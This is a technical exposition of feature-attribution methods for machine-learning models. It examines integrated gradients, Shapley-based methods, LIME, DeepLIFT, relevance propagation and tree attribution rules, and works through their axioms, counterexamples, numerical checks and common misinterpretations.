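In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients in two steps, both of which turned out to have gaps. They claimed first that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and then that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They noted that averages over several paths, such as baseline Shapley, can satisfy all these axioms too.

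For the claim about path methods, they cited a theorem that Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, and it considers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that neither assumption about costs and shares holds for neural networks, and give a counterexample.

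Take f = ab, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), and follow the path

(0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0)

The first leg does not change the output, the second gives 1 to a, and the third gives −1 to b. This path method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could give a negative contribution here. The method violates missingness, because b gets −1 even though its value equals its baseline. The earlier claim that completeness implies sensitivity (a) therefore holds for monotone paths, on which a feature with equal start and end values never moves, but not for all methods.

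Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no contribution be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. It is an open question whether every method is still an average of paths of some kind if this axiom is dropped.

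Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry argument in 2021. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. With two features, a method could follow the straight line in those cases and switch feature a before feature b in all others, and it would satisfy symmetry without being integrated gradients.

Affine scale invariance and symmetry together determine the path when every feature differs from its baseline value. A change of units can then turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones, so the path between those two points determines the path between any other such pair. Symmetry requires all the features to move together on that path, which gives the straight line.

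Sundararajan and Najmi made another uniqueness claim in 2020, based on linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry. Their proof changes the units so that the baseline is zero and the input is nonnegative. It then writes the model as the difference between two non-decreasing functions, treats each as a cost to share, and subtracts the shares. But the axioms this step uses, linearity and affine scale invariance, don't ensure that the shares are nonnegative. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample for models with one feature. The rule that returns f(x') − f(x), the correct contribution with the wrong sign, satisfies both axioms but assigns a negative share when the cost rises. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom repairs this proof as well.

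Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper of 2025 gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies:

| Basis | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A single path | Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, use of one monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
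| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity; also non-decreasing positivity for networks with kinks |
| Products of powers | Division in proportion to the exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Symmetric monotonicity compares contributions per unit of change in a feature. If one feature's gradient never exceeds another's between the baseline and the input, its contribution per unit must not exceed the other's either. In (a + b)³, the two gradients are always equal, so the contributions per unit must be equal. Integrated gradients gives 36 for both, but baseline Shapley gives 34 and 46. Continuity under Taylor approximation requires that as polynomials approach a smooth model, their contributions approach the model's.

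These results don't show that integrated gradients is better than baseline Shapley. The single-path result excludes baseline Shapley by assumption, and the other three each include a condition that favours integrated gradients on the cube or on ab². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

### Does the criticism reach baseline Shapley?

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry. The claim also requires completeness, because a method that gives every feature zero satisfies the other five axioms. The preprint includes completeness in the cost-sharing theorem behind the claim but omits it from the claim itself.

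The proof uses the same reduction to cost sharing, so it has the same gap. But the rule with the wrong sign violates completeness and demand monotonicity, so it doesn't refute the claim. Adding missingness would keep the shares nonnegative, because a feature at its baseline value would get zero, and by demand monotonicity its contribution couldn't fall below zero as its value rose from there.

A second gap is that the cost-sharing results assume the function has a continuous gradient, but the gradient of a network with ReLU units jumps at kinks. Schut and colleagues leave open whether the uniqueness results for baseline Shapley extend to such networks.

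### Where the integral is undefined

Kinks usually cause no problem for integrated gradients, because the straight line crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect an integral. The exception is a line that runs along a kink. For max(a, b), the larger of two features, the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Software still returns attributions, but they depend on how the network is coded. A network can compute the maximum of a and b as ReLU(a − b) + b or as ReLU(b − a) + a. If the software sets the gradient of ReLU at zero to 0, the first version gives all the credit to b and the second gives it all to a. This violates both symmetry and implementation invariance.

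A user can avoid the problem by replacing ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. Each feature then gets ½ for every α, as it does under baseline Shapley. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the softplus contributions approach the ReLU contributions whenever the line runs almost entirely through regions where the ReLU model is smooth. This diagonal does not meet that condition.

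Near the diagonal, the integral exists, but a small change in the input can change the contributions sharply. At (1.01, 1), a gets 1.01 and b gets 0, while at (1, 1.01) the contributions are reversed. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the contributions change gradually with the input if the model's gradient does, but that this can fail for networks with ReLU or max functions.

### Other paths

Integrated gradients often produces speckled maps for images, with positive and negative pixels side by side. Several researchers have tried to reduce this noise by changing the path. For example, guided integrated gradients moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives at each step, to avoid regions where the gradient changes sharply for unrelated reasons.

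Such a method keeps completeness, which holds for any path, but it can lose linearity because each model has its own path. Adding the contributions for two models requires collecting their gradients along the same path. In Schut and colleagues' deletion test, guided integrated gradients did worse than the ordinary version on two of three networks, including ResNet-50, where it scored 0.102 against 0.060.

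Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The path depends on the image but not on the model, so the method still satisfies linearity. But the path may not be monotone, because a pixel can become brighter and then darker as the image sharpens. A pixel can then get a negative contribution even if the model's output never falls when a pixel becomes brighter. "Attribution in Scale and Space", which introduced the method, claimed a uniqueness result based on Friedman's theorem, but Lundstrom and colleagues refuted it with another path that reverses direction.

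### Internal activations

Researchers also use integrated gradients to find which units inside a network matter for a prediction. Suppose the early layers compute activations h = H(x), and the later layers compute the output G(h). The user can treat h as the input to G, but must then choose a baseline for the activations. Zeros, the mean activations and H(x') can all give different attributions. If the user chooses the mean activations at two successive layers, the contributions at those layers generally don't divide the same total, because running the first layer's mean through the second layer generally doesn't give the second layer's mean.

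The axes of a hidden layer are also partly arbitrary, because combinations of units can describe the same activations as single units. A straight line between two activation vectors stays straight after such a change of axes, but baseline Shapley would follow different edges, so the network would process different activations.

A method called conductance keeps the baseline and the straight line at the original input and follows the activations they produce. The contribution of unit j is

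∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hj × dhj/dt dt

For example, let the hidden units be h1 = a² and h2 = b, and let the output be h1h2. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, conductance gives ⅔ to h1 and ⅓ to h2. A straight line between the same two points in the hidden layer gives ½ to each. Both divisions are complete, but they differ because the activations follow a curve in the first and a straight line in the second. In a deep network, the curve can also reverse direction, so conductance is not guaranteed to satisfy non-decreasing positivity.

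Lundstrom and colleagues extended conductance to find the units responsible for one region of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the units in a convolutional layer by how much each unit contributed through the pixels around the right-hand light, then set the top 1% to zero. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the integrated-gradients map shifted to the left-hand light. When they instead zeroed the top 1% by conductance for the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the map became scattered.

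## Checking an attribution against its axioms

A user can test an attribution against most axioms by rerunning the method on a slightly altered model or input. The altered model can be a short function wrapped around the original, so it needs no retraining.

| Axiom | Test | What a failure usually points to |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Add up the contributions and compare the total with the prediction minus the base value. | Numerical error, the wrong output or baseline, or a method that doesn't guarantee the sum |
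| Dummy | Add a column that the model never reads. It should get zero. | Sampling error, or a conditional value function |
| Symmetry | Replace a feature with two copies and give the model their mean. The copies should get equal contributions. | Sampling error, or a method that treats features in a fixed order |
| Linearity | Explain two models and their sum with the same settings. The contributions should add up. | Different random samples, a penalty that drops features, or a path that depends on the model |
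| Missingness | Set a feature to its baseline value. It should get zero. | Sampling error, or a different baseline from the one intended |
| Consistency | Change the model so that a feature adds more in every combination. Its contribution should not fall. | A method that uses one order of the features |
| Implementation invariance | Rewrite part of the model without changing any output. The contributions should stay the same. | A method that works backwards through the model's parts |

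One clear failure proves that the method, as the user ran it, violates the axiom. A pass covers only the case tested.

### The sum

With integrated gradients, checking whether the attributions sum to the change in output tests the numerical integration. For f = 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises by 0.993. Since x is the only feature, its attribution should be 0.993. But the gradient falls from 5 at the baseline to 0.03 at the input, so the computed attribution depends on where the software evaluates the gradient.

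| Where each step takes the gradient | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1.571 | 1.044 |
| Midpoint | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Right end | 0.578 | 0.944 |

Taking ten times as many steps reduces the error to roughly a tenth when the gradient is taken at either end of each step, and to about a hundredth when it is taken at the midpoint. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system because it was so nonlinear. Their published formula takes the gradient at the right end of each step. In this example, it needs 50 steps to come within 5%, while the midpoint version needs five.

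If the gap doesn't shrink as the number of steps increases, something else is causing it. The user may have explained the log-odds but compared the sum of the contributions with a change in probability, or used the mean input as the baseline but compared the sum with the mean output. The model's output may also have jumps, as a decision tree's does. Integrated gradients leaves out these jumps, so a tree's contributions add up to zero no matter how many steps the software uses.

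The sum can also be right when the individual contributions are wrong. For f = e^(−5b) − e^(−5a), the output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The correct contributions are 0.993 for a and −0.993 for b. Using five steps, with the gradient taken at the left end of each, gives 1.571 and −1.571, and the errors cancel in the sum. A safer test is to double the number of steps and compare each contribution with its earlier value.

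Some software makes the comparison automatically. As of 2025, the tree explainer in the SHAP package checked the sum against the model's output by default and stopped with an error if the two differed by more than a small tolerance. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, could return the difference, called the "convergence delta", along with the contributions, but the user had to decide whether it was small enough.

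### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values by regression. It looks for the numbers φ0 and φi that minimise

ΣS π(S) × [v(S) − φ0 − Σi∈S φi]²

with the weights

π(S) = (M − 1)/[C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets with |S| features. Lundberg and Lee show that the solution over all sets is the Shapley value. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit must be exact. In practice, the software fixes φ0 at the base value, forces the contributions to sum to the prediction minus the base value, and fits only the remaining sets.

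The model 2b + 4ab + 6abc from the section on the Shapley value is an example. It has three features, so the six remaining sets all have a weight of ⅓. Each set implies a contribution for one feature. With only a present, the output is 0, which implies a contribution of 0 for a. With b and c present, the output is 2, which implies a contribution of 10 for a because the total is 12.

| Feature | Implied when it is present alone | Implied when only it is absent | Average | Fitted contribution |
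|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The averages add up to 15, which is 3 too many, so the regression subtracts 1 from each and arrives at the Shapley values.

With 30 features there are over a billion sets, so the software draws a sample. Here is what happens if the sample contains only three of the six sets:

| Sets in the regression | a | b | c | Sum |
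|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| The three single features | 3⅓ | 5⅓ | 3⅓ | 12 |
| The three pairs | 4⅔ | 6⅔ | ⅔ | 12 |

The contribution of c varies by a factor of five, but the sum is always exact. Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the values of v with no features present and with all features present are enough to guarantee this. The sum therefore contains no information about the sampling error.

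Adding a column that the model doesn't use is a more informative check. Suppose the model is ab and the added column is c. If a regression uses only the three inputs with a single feature present, the output is 0 each time, so the regression divides the total of 1 equally and c gets ⅓ instead of 0. In a larger problem, the contributions of a few unused columns give a rough idea of the error in the other contributions, though features with strong interactions can have larger errors.

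The standard check is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and see how much each contribution varies. This reveals variance but not bias, an error that all the runs share. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from census data 250 times and found that variance made up nearly all of Kernel SHAP's error. They proved that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but could not prove that the estimates are unbiased for a given sample size. Sarpong and Commey therefore claim more than Covert and Lee could prove when they describe the estimates as equal to the Shapley values in expectation.

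Covert and Lee also built a provably unbiased version. On the census data, it needed 30 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy, so they recommend the original.

In their experiments, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of sampled sets, so halving the error takes four times as many sets. They use this to decide when to stop sampling. The user computes several independent estimates from small samples, measures the standard deviation for each feature and scales it to the full sample size. Sampling can stop when the largest scaled standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest contributions. For example, if the contributions range from −0.05 to 0.15, the gap is 0.2 and the limit is 0.002. If the largest standard deviation across runs of 500 sets is 0.01, five times the limit, the full calculation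 needs about 25 × 500 = 12,500 sets.

To reduce the number of samples needed, the software pairs each set it draws with the set of all the other features and runs both. In the example above, the set with only a gives an estimate of 0 for a and its partner gives 10, so their average is the correct value, 5. Across four datasets, this pairing cut the number of samples by a factor of nine on average.

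Exact enumeration can catch errors that every run shares, such as those from a penalty that pushes small contributions to zero. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets. A user with more features can merge them into ten groups, or fix all but ten at their values in the explained input, and compute the exact Shapley values of this smaller problem. The user can then run Kernel SHAP on the same problem with the planned settings and compare its results with the exact values to see whether those settings work. The full problem will still need more subsets.

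### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which also fits a simple model to outputs for altered copies of the input. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and can add a penalty to keep the explanation short. The regression fits φ0 along with the contributions, and because all the weights are finite, nothing forces their total to equal the prediction.

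Suppose the model is ab, explained at (1, 1), and each hidden feature halves a copy's weight. The four copies then have weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and without a penalty the fitted explanation is

g = −4/9 + ⅔za + ⅔zb

With both features present, g is 8/9, but the prediction is 1. The contributions add up to 1⅓, while the output rises by 1. More samples wouldn't remove either mismatch, because the regression already includes every possible copy. A user of LIME should report the difference between g and the prediction, because it measures how badly the linear model fits at the input it is supposed to explain.

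The contributions also depend on how fast the weights fall. If each hidden feature divides the weight by 100, a and b get 0.99 each. This is close to the result of removing each feature separately from the full input, which counts the interaction twice.

Repeating LIME with different random seeds measures its sampling error, but not its distance from the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee ran 200 repetitions at each sample size on two decision trees and found that LIME's values could differ considerably from the SHAP values. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME can miss a feature if all the altered copies of the input stay in a region where the model's output is constant.

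### DeepLIFT and the bias terms

DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and on the explained input, and records how much each unit's value changes. Writing Δ for a change, it then works backwards with three rules:

- In a linear layer y = β + Σ wi xi, input i contributes wi Δxi to Δy. The bias β is the same in both runs, so it cancels.
- At an activation function such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets a multiplier of Δy/Δx, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.
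- To get from a feature to the output, the method multiplies the weights and multipliers along each path through the network and adds up the paths. The feature's contribution is this total times the feature's own change.

Shrikumar and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT's contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. DeepLIFT never assigns any contribution to a bias. For ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0, the output at x = 11 is 1, and DeepLIFT gives x a contribution of 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input would give 11 to x and −10 to the bias. With that method, x's contribution also jumps from 0 to about 10 as x rises past 10.

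Sundararajan and colleagues use two networks to test implementation invariance:

first: ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))

second: ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

The two functions return the same output for every input. If a is below 1, both return 0, and otherwise ReLU(a) − 1 equals ReLU(a − 1). The output rises from 0 at the baseline of zeros to 1 at the input (3, 1).

| Method | First network: a, b | Second network: a, b |
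|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 1½, −½ | 1½, −½ |
| Integrated gradients | 1½, −½ | 1½, −½ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1½, −½ | 2, −1 |

In the first network, the input of the last ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. In the second, both go from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. So DeepLIFT's result depends on whether the programmer subtracts the 1 before or after the inner ReLU.

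The same pair of networks shows that DeepLIFT violates consistency, which Lundberg and Lee's flawed theorem could not establish. Feature a adds the same amounts in both networks, so consistency applies in both directions and requires a's contributions to be equal, but DeepLIFT gives 1½ and 2. DeepLIFT also violates the dummy axiom. Subtracting the second network from the first gives a network that always returns 0, yet DeepLIFT assigns −½ to a and +½ to b.

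### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the prediction itself instead of a change in output, and passes it back as "relevance". It is a family of rules. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse one of them, the ε-rule. If unit j has the input zj = βj + Σ wji xi, then unit i in the layer below receives

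ri = Σj [wji xi/(zj + ε × sign(zj))] × rj

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The user never chooses a baseline, but Lundberg and Lee describe the method as DeepLIFT with the reference value of every unit fixed at zero. A network with biases may have no input that sets every unit to zero. In the first network above, for example, the last ReLU receives −1 when all the inputs are zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions return 0 for an input of 0.

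If a network has biases, the feature contributions may not add up to the prediction. For networks with only ReLU activations, the ε-rule is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input, apart from the effect of ε. At (3, 1), this assigns 3 to a and −1 to b, which total 2, but the prediction is 1. The missing −1 is the bias's share. A user who finds such a gap can add up the shares of all the biases and check whether the total accounts for it.

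The ε-rule can even attribute an entire prediction to a bias. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the rule assigns nothing to x and the whole output of 1 to the bias, although the output would be 0 at x = 0. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 assigns the full 1 to x.

The activation function also affects the ε-rule's attributions. The rule multiplies by an activation's output divided by its input, and for the logistic curve this ratio is about 50 at an input of 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed to produce meaningful attributions with such functions because a few features got almost all the relevance.

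Sundararajan and colleagues report that relevance propagation gives different attributions for the two networks above. The ε-rule described here gives 3 and −1 for both, because their gradients are the same, so the reported result can't be true of this rule. Anyone who reports relevance scores should therefore say which rule produced them.

### Products, maxima and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT's attributions can fail to add up to the change in output from the baseline when a network multiplies two of its own units, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(a − 1) × ReLU(b). With a = 3, b = 2 and a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 4, but applying the ordinary gradient at the product gives 4 to each feature, for a total of 8.

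Using the gradient of a maximum can cause a similar error. If the baseline is (0, 3) and the input is (5, 1), max(a, b) rises by 2, from 3 to 5, but multiplying the gradient at the input by the change in a attributes 5 to a. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how to handle maxima.

A user can find the faulty operation by checking the sum at each layer, starting from the output. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* relies on the same property to explain chains of different models, such as a neural network that feeds a tree model. The contributions must be complete at every stage for the total to be right.

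The Rescale rule also has a weakness that checking the sum of the contributions doesn't detect. If a network computes min(a, b) as a − ReLU(a − b), the rule assigns the whole output to the smaller feature. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative inputs of each activation and computes the Shapley value of these two groups. At (a, b) = (5, 1), the ReLU's input has a positive part of 5 and a negative part of −1. The positive part adds 5 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 4½, and the negative part averages −½. Feature a then gets 5 − 4½ = ½, and b gets ½, the same as under baseline Shapley. RevealCancel can also assign contributions to noise, and on simulated DNA data it worked better when they used it in only one layer.

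Deep SHAP extends this idea by computing the Shapley value of each component and multiplying the results backwards through the network. For maxima, Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially. In the example above, it gives 3 to a and −1 to b, which sum to the rise of 2.

But combining exact Shapley values for the parts of a network does not give exact Shapley values for the whole, so Deep SHAP's division of abc depends on the brackets. If the network computes (ab)c, the last step gives ½ to ab and ½ to c, and the first step then splits ab's ½ equally between a and b, leaving each with ¼. If it computes a(bc), a gets ½ and b and c get ¼ each. This violates implementation invariance. It also violates symmetry, because the three features have equal values and the same role in the product.

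*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP attributions as biased estimates of Shapley values. Rerunning either method gives the same error, so to check for it a user has to compare the attributions with exact Shapley values or with a well-converged Kernel SHAP run that uses the same output and baselines. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) traces the approximation to the Rescale rule, which finds the exact contribution of each activation but then divides it among the inputs as if the activation were linear.

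A correct Deep SHAP attribution appears to fail the sum check if the wrong base value is used, and the right one depends on the version. Lundberg and Lee's formulas use the mean input as the reference, so the contributions add up to the prediction minus the output at the mean input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a version that averages DeepLIFT's results over several baselines, so the contributions add up to the prediction minus the mean output over those baselines.

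### The path-based rule for trees

Before TreeSHAP, the usual way to explain a single prediction of a tree model was a rule by Ando Saabas. Each node of a decision tree has a mean output, taken over the training records that reach it. The rule follows the input being explained down the tree and credits each change in this mean to the feature that the node splits on. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, noted that the then-newest version of XGBoost, a popular package for tree models, used this rule.

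Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that it violates consistency. Their two trees predict a risk score from fever and cough, and the four combinations are equally common:

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |
| Mean output | 20 | 25 |
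| First split | Fever | Cough |

Tree B gives the same output as tree A, with 10 added whenever the patient has a cough. For a patient with both fever and cough, the mean output in tree A goes from 20 to 40 after the split on fever and to 80 after the split on cough, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In tree B, the mean goes from 25 to 50 after the split on cough and to 90 after the split on fever, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

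| Rule | Tree A: fever | Tree A: cough | Tree B: fever | Tree B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough adds 20 or 40 in tree A, depending on whether fever is already present, and 25 or 45 in tree B. It adds 5 more in tree B in both cases, and its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35, but its path-based contribution falls from 40 to 25. Both methods' contributions sum to the correct totals, 60 for tree A and 65 for tree B, so checking completeness would not detect the problem.

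The rule fails because it considers the features only in the order of the splits. If tree B had kept fever as its first split, cough would have got 45 and the rule would have passed the test. A user who tests a tree method for consistency should therefore retrain or rearrange the tree after the change.

Tree A also shows a failure of symmetry, because fever and cough have the same role in the tree but receive unequal contributions. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the tree's 60 points, and the most common answer was an equal split.

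### Methods and axioms

Integrated gradients passes every test above except consistency. With a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 1), the models ab and ab² have the same output for every combination of present and absent features, so consistency requires the same contributions for both. Integrated gradients assigns the feature a ½ in the first model and ⅓ in the second.

Three other entries in the table also need an example:

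- LIME can credit an unused feature. Suppose the model is ab, c is unused, and only copies with all three features or exactly one have any weight. The regression then gives ½ to each feature, including c.
- DeepLIFT can violate symmetry. At (1, 1), the network a − ReLU(a − b) sends 0 into its ReLU, the same as at the baseline. The Rescale rule then uses the gradient, and if the software sets this to 0, a gets 1 and b gets 0.
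- The path-based rule can credit a feature that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a and c are always equal, and half the records are at 0 and half at 1. A tree can compute a by splitting on c first and then on a in both branches. At (1, 1), c gets ½ and a gets nothing.

The table applies to exact arithmetic and, for methods that take a baseline, to a single baseline. It leaves out missingness, which Lundberg and Lee report that all six of the earlier methods they studied satisfy, including LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation.

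| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Symmetry | Linearity | Consistency | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, all sets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP, sampled sets | Yes | Approximately | Approximately | Yes, with the same sets and no penalty | Approximately | Yes, with the same sets |
| Integrated gradients, where the integral exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
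| LIME | No | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes, with the same copies and no penalty | Not guaranteed | Yes, with the same copies |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes, except at products and maxima | No | No | Yes, for networks added in a last layer | No | No |
| Deep SHAP | Yes | No | No | Yes, for networks added in a last layer | No | No |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule, ReLU networks | Only without biases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
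| Path-based rule for trees | Yes | No | No | Yes, tree by tree | No | No |

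## What the contributions do and do not tell a reader

A chart of contributions usually shows one bar per feature and leaves out the information needed to interpret the bars. Take the classifier with log-odds −4 + 4a + 2b, explained at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). On the probability scale, baseline Shapley gives a a contribution of 0.622. Written out in full, this means:

The predicted probability is 0.881 for this input and 0.018 for the baseline, a difference of 0.863. Feature a accounts for 0.622 of that difference. This is the average rise in the probability when a changes from 0 to 1, over the two orders in which a and b can change.

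To interpret a contribution, a reader needs to know the output, the baseline and the rule of division. Readers who see only "a: 0.622" have to guess all three, and they often misinterpret the number.

### Common misreadings

Sarpong and Commey list three claims that have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its contribution, and that it matters more to the phenomenon itself than another feature does.

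A feature's contribution does not measure how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. In this example, a contributes 0.622, but with b held at 1, setting a back to 0 lowers the probability by 0.762, and raising a from 1 to 2 adds only 0.117.

The sign of a contribution does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one feature and computes f = x(4 − x), with a baseline of 0. At x = 3 the output is 3, so completeness alone gives x a contribution of +3. But increasing x from there lowers the output, which reaches 0 at x = 4.

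A contribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. A feature that the model uses still gets zero if it equals its baseline value, and it can get zero if its positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, each feature adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so both contributions average to zero. Changing either feature alone to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

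This mistake can affect medical decisions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. If the effects of two criteria cancelled as they do for a and b, removing one of them could change the result considerably.

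Contributions also don't identify causes in the world. Suppose a model estimates the probability of an infection from a patient's temperature. Entering a lower temperature would lower the estimate, but a drug that brings down the fever wouldn't cure the infection. Sarpong and Commey reject all three claims unless the user makes strong assumptions about how the data arose. That is too strict for the claim that a feature caused the prediction. With a single baseline or the interventional value function, a contribution is an average of the effects that changing the model's inputs has on its output, though it is a mistake to extend those effects to the patient.

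### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some of these misreadings can't be corrected by any better method of interpreting the contributions. They consider a user who sees only the contributions and wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within δ of its current value. The user has two candidate answers, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls".

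A test is any rule that converts the contributions into a probability of answering "falls". Its specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise, and its sensitivity is its lowest over all the models that fall. A user who ignores the contributions and answers "falls" with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. Their theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method, every test satisfies

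specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature is continuous, and at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the interval around its current value.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include those that behave in either candidate way inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

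Their "linear" axiom is narrower than the usual one. It applies to models that add up one function per feature, and it requires each feature's contribution to be the same as if its function were the whole model. By completeness, that contribution is the function's value at the explained input minus its average over the baselines, as for each factor in a scorecard. Changing the function only outside the interval the user asked about can therefore still change the contribution.

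For example, suppose the explained input is x = 2, the baseline is x = 0, and the interval is 1.5 to 2.5. One model is f = x. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1.5, and then falls as 4 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the explained input, so x contributes 2 in both, although at x = 2 the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. If the second model output 7 at the baseline instead of 0, x would contribute −5, even though the model's outputs inside the interval would be the same.

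Because specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, one such pair of models is enough to reduce a test to random guessing in this sense, though the test might still be right for nearly every network people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages, for models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and a baseline population with mean 0 and variance 0.64, the contribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

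They state that the signs differ at least 25% of the time for every baseline distribution whose mean of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. This is false as stated, because the proof leaves out the mean of x and holds only when that mean is zero. With 0.8 as the single baseline, the mean of x² is again 0.64, but the contribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs differ only 2% of the time. This baseline is close to the explained input, so the contribution follows the slope much more closely.

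The theorem covers integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave the proof to future work.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. That conclusion doesn't follow, because in the proof every complete and linear method assigns the same contribution to the feature in question, so they all violate faithfulness in the same way.

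### Tests on trained networks

To see whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and explained 20 test inputs per network. For each feature they tested, they varied its value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. They then tried to predict two things from the attribution:

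- whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, using the signed contribution
- whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature, using the size of the contribution.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

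The image results provide little evidence about SHAP in particular, because the experiments treated single pixels as features and even the gradient failed. The tabular results are more informative, but both tasks concern small changes around the input, which suits local methods. A contribution measured against a distant baseline concerns a different change, the one from that baseline to the input. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using contributions to advise someone whether to raise or lower a feature, but they don't count against the full reading given at the start of this section.

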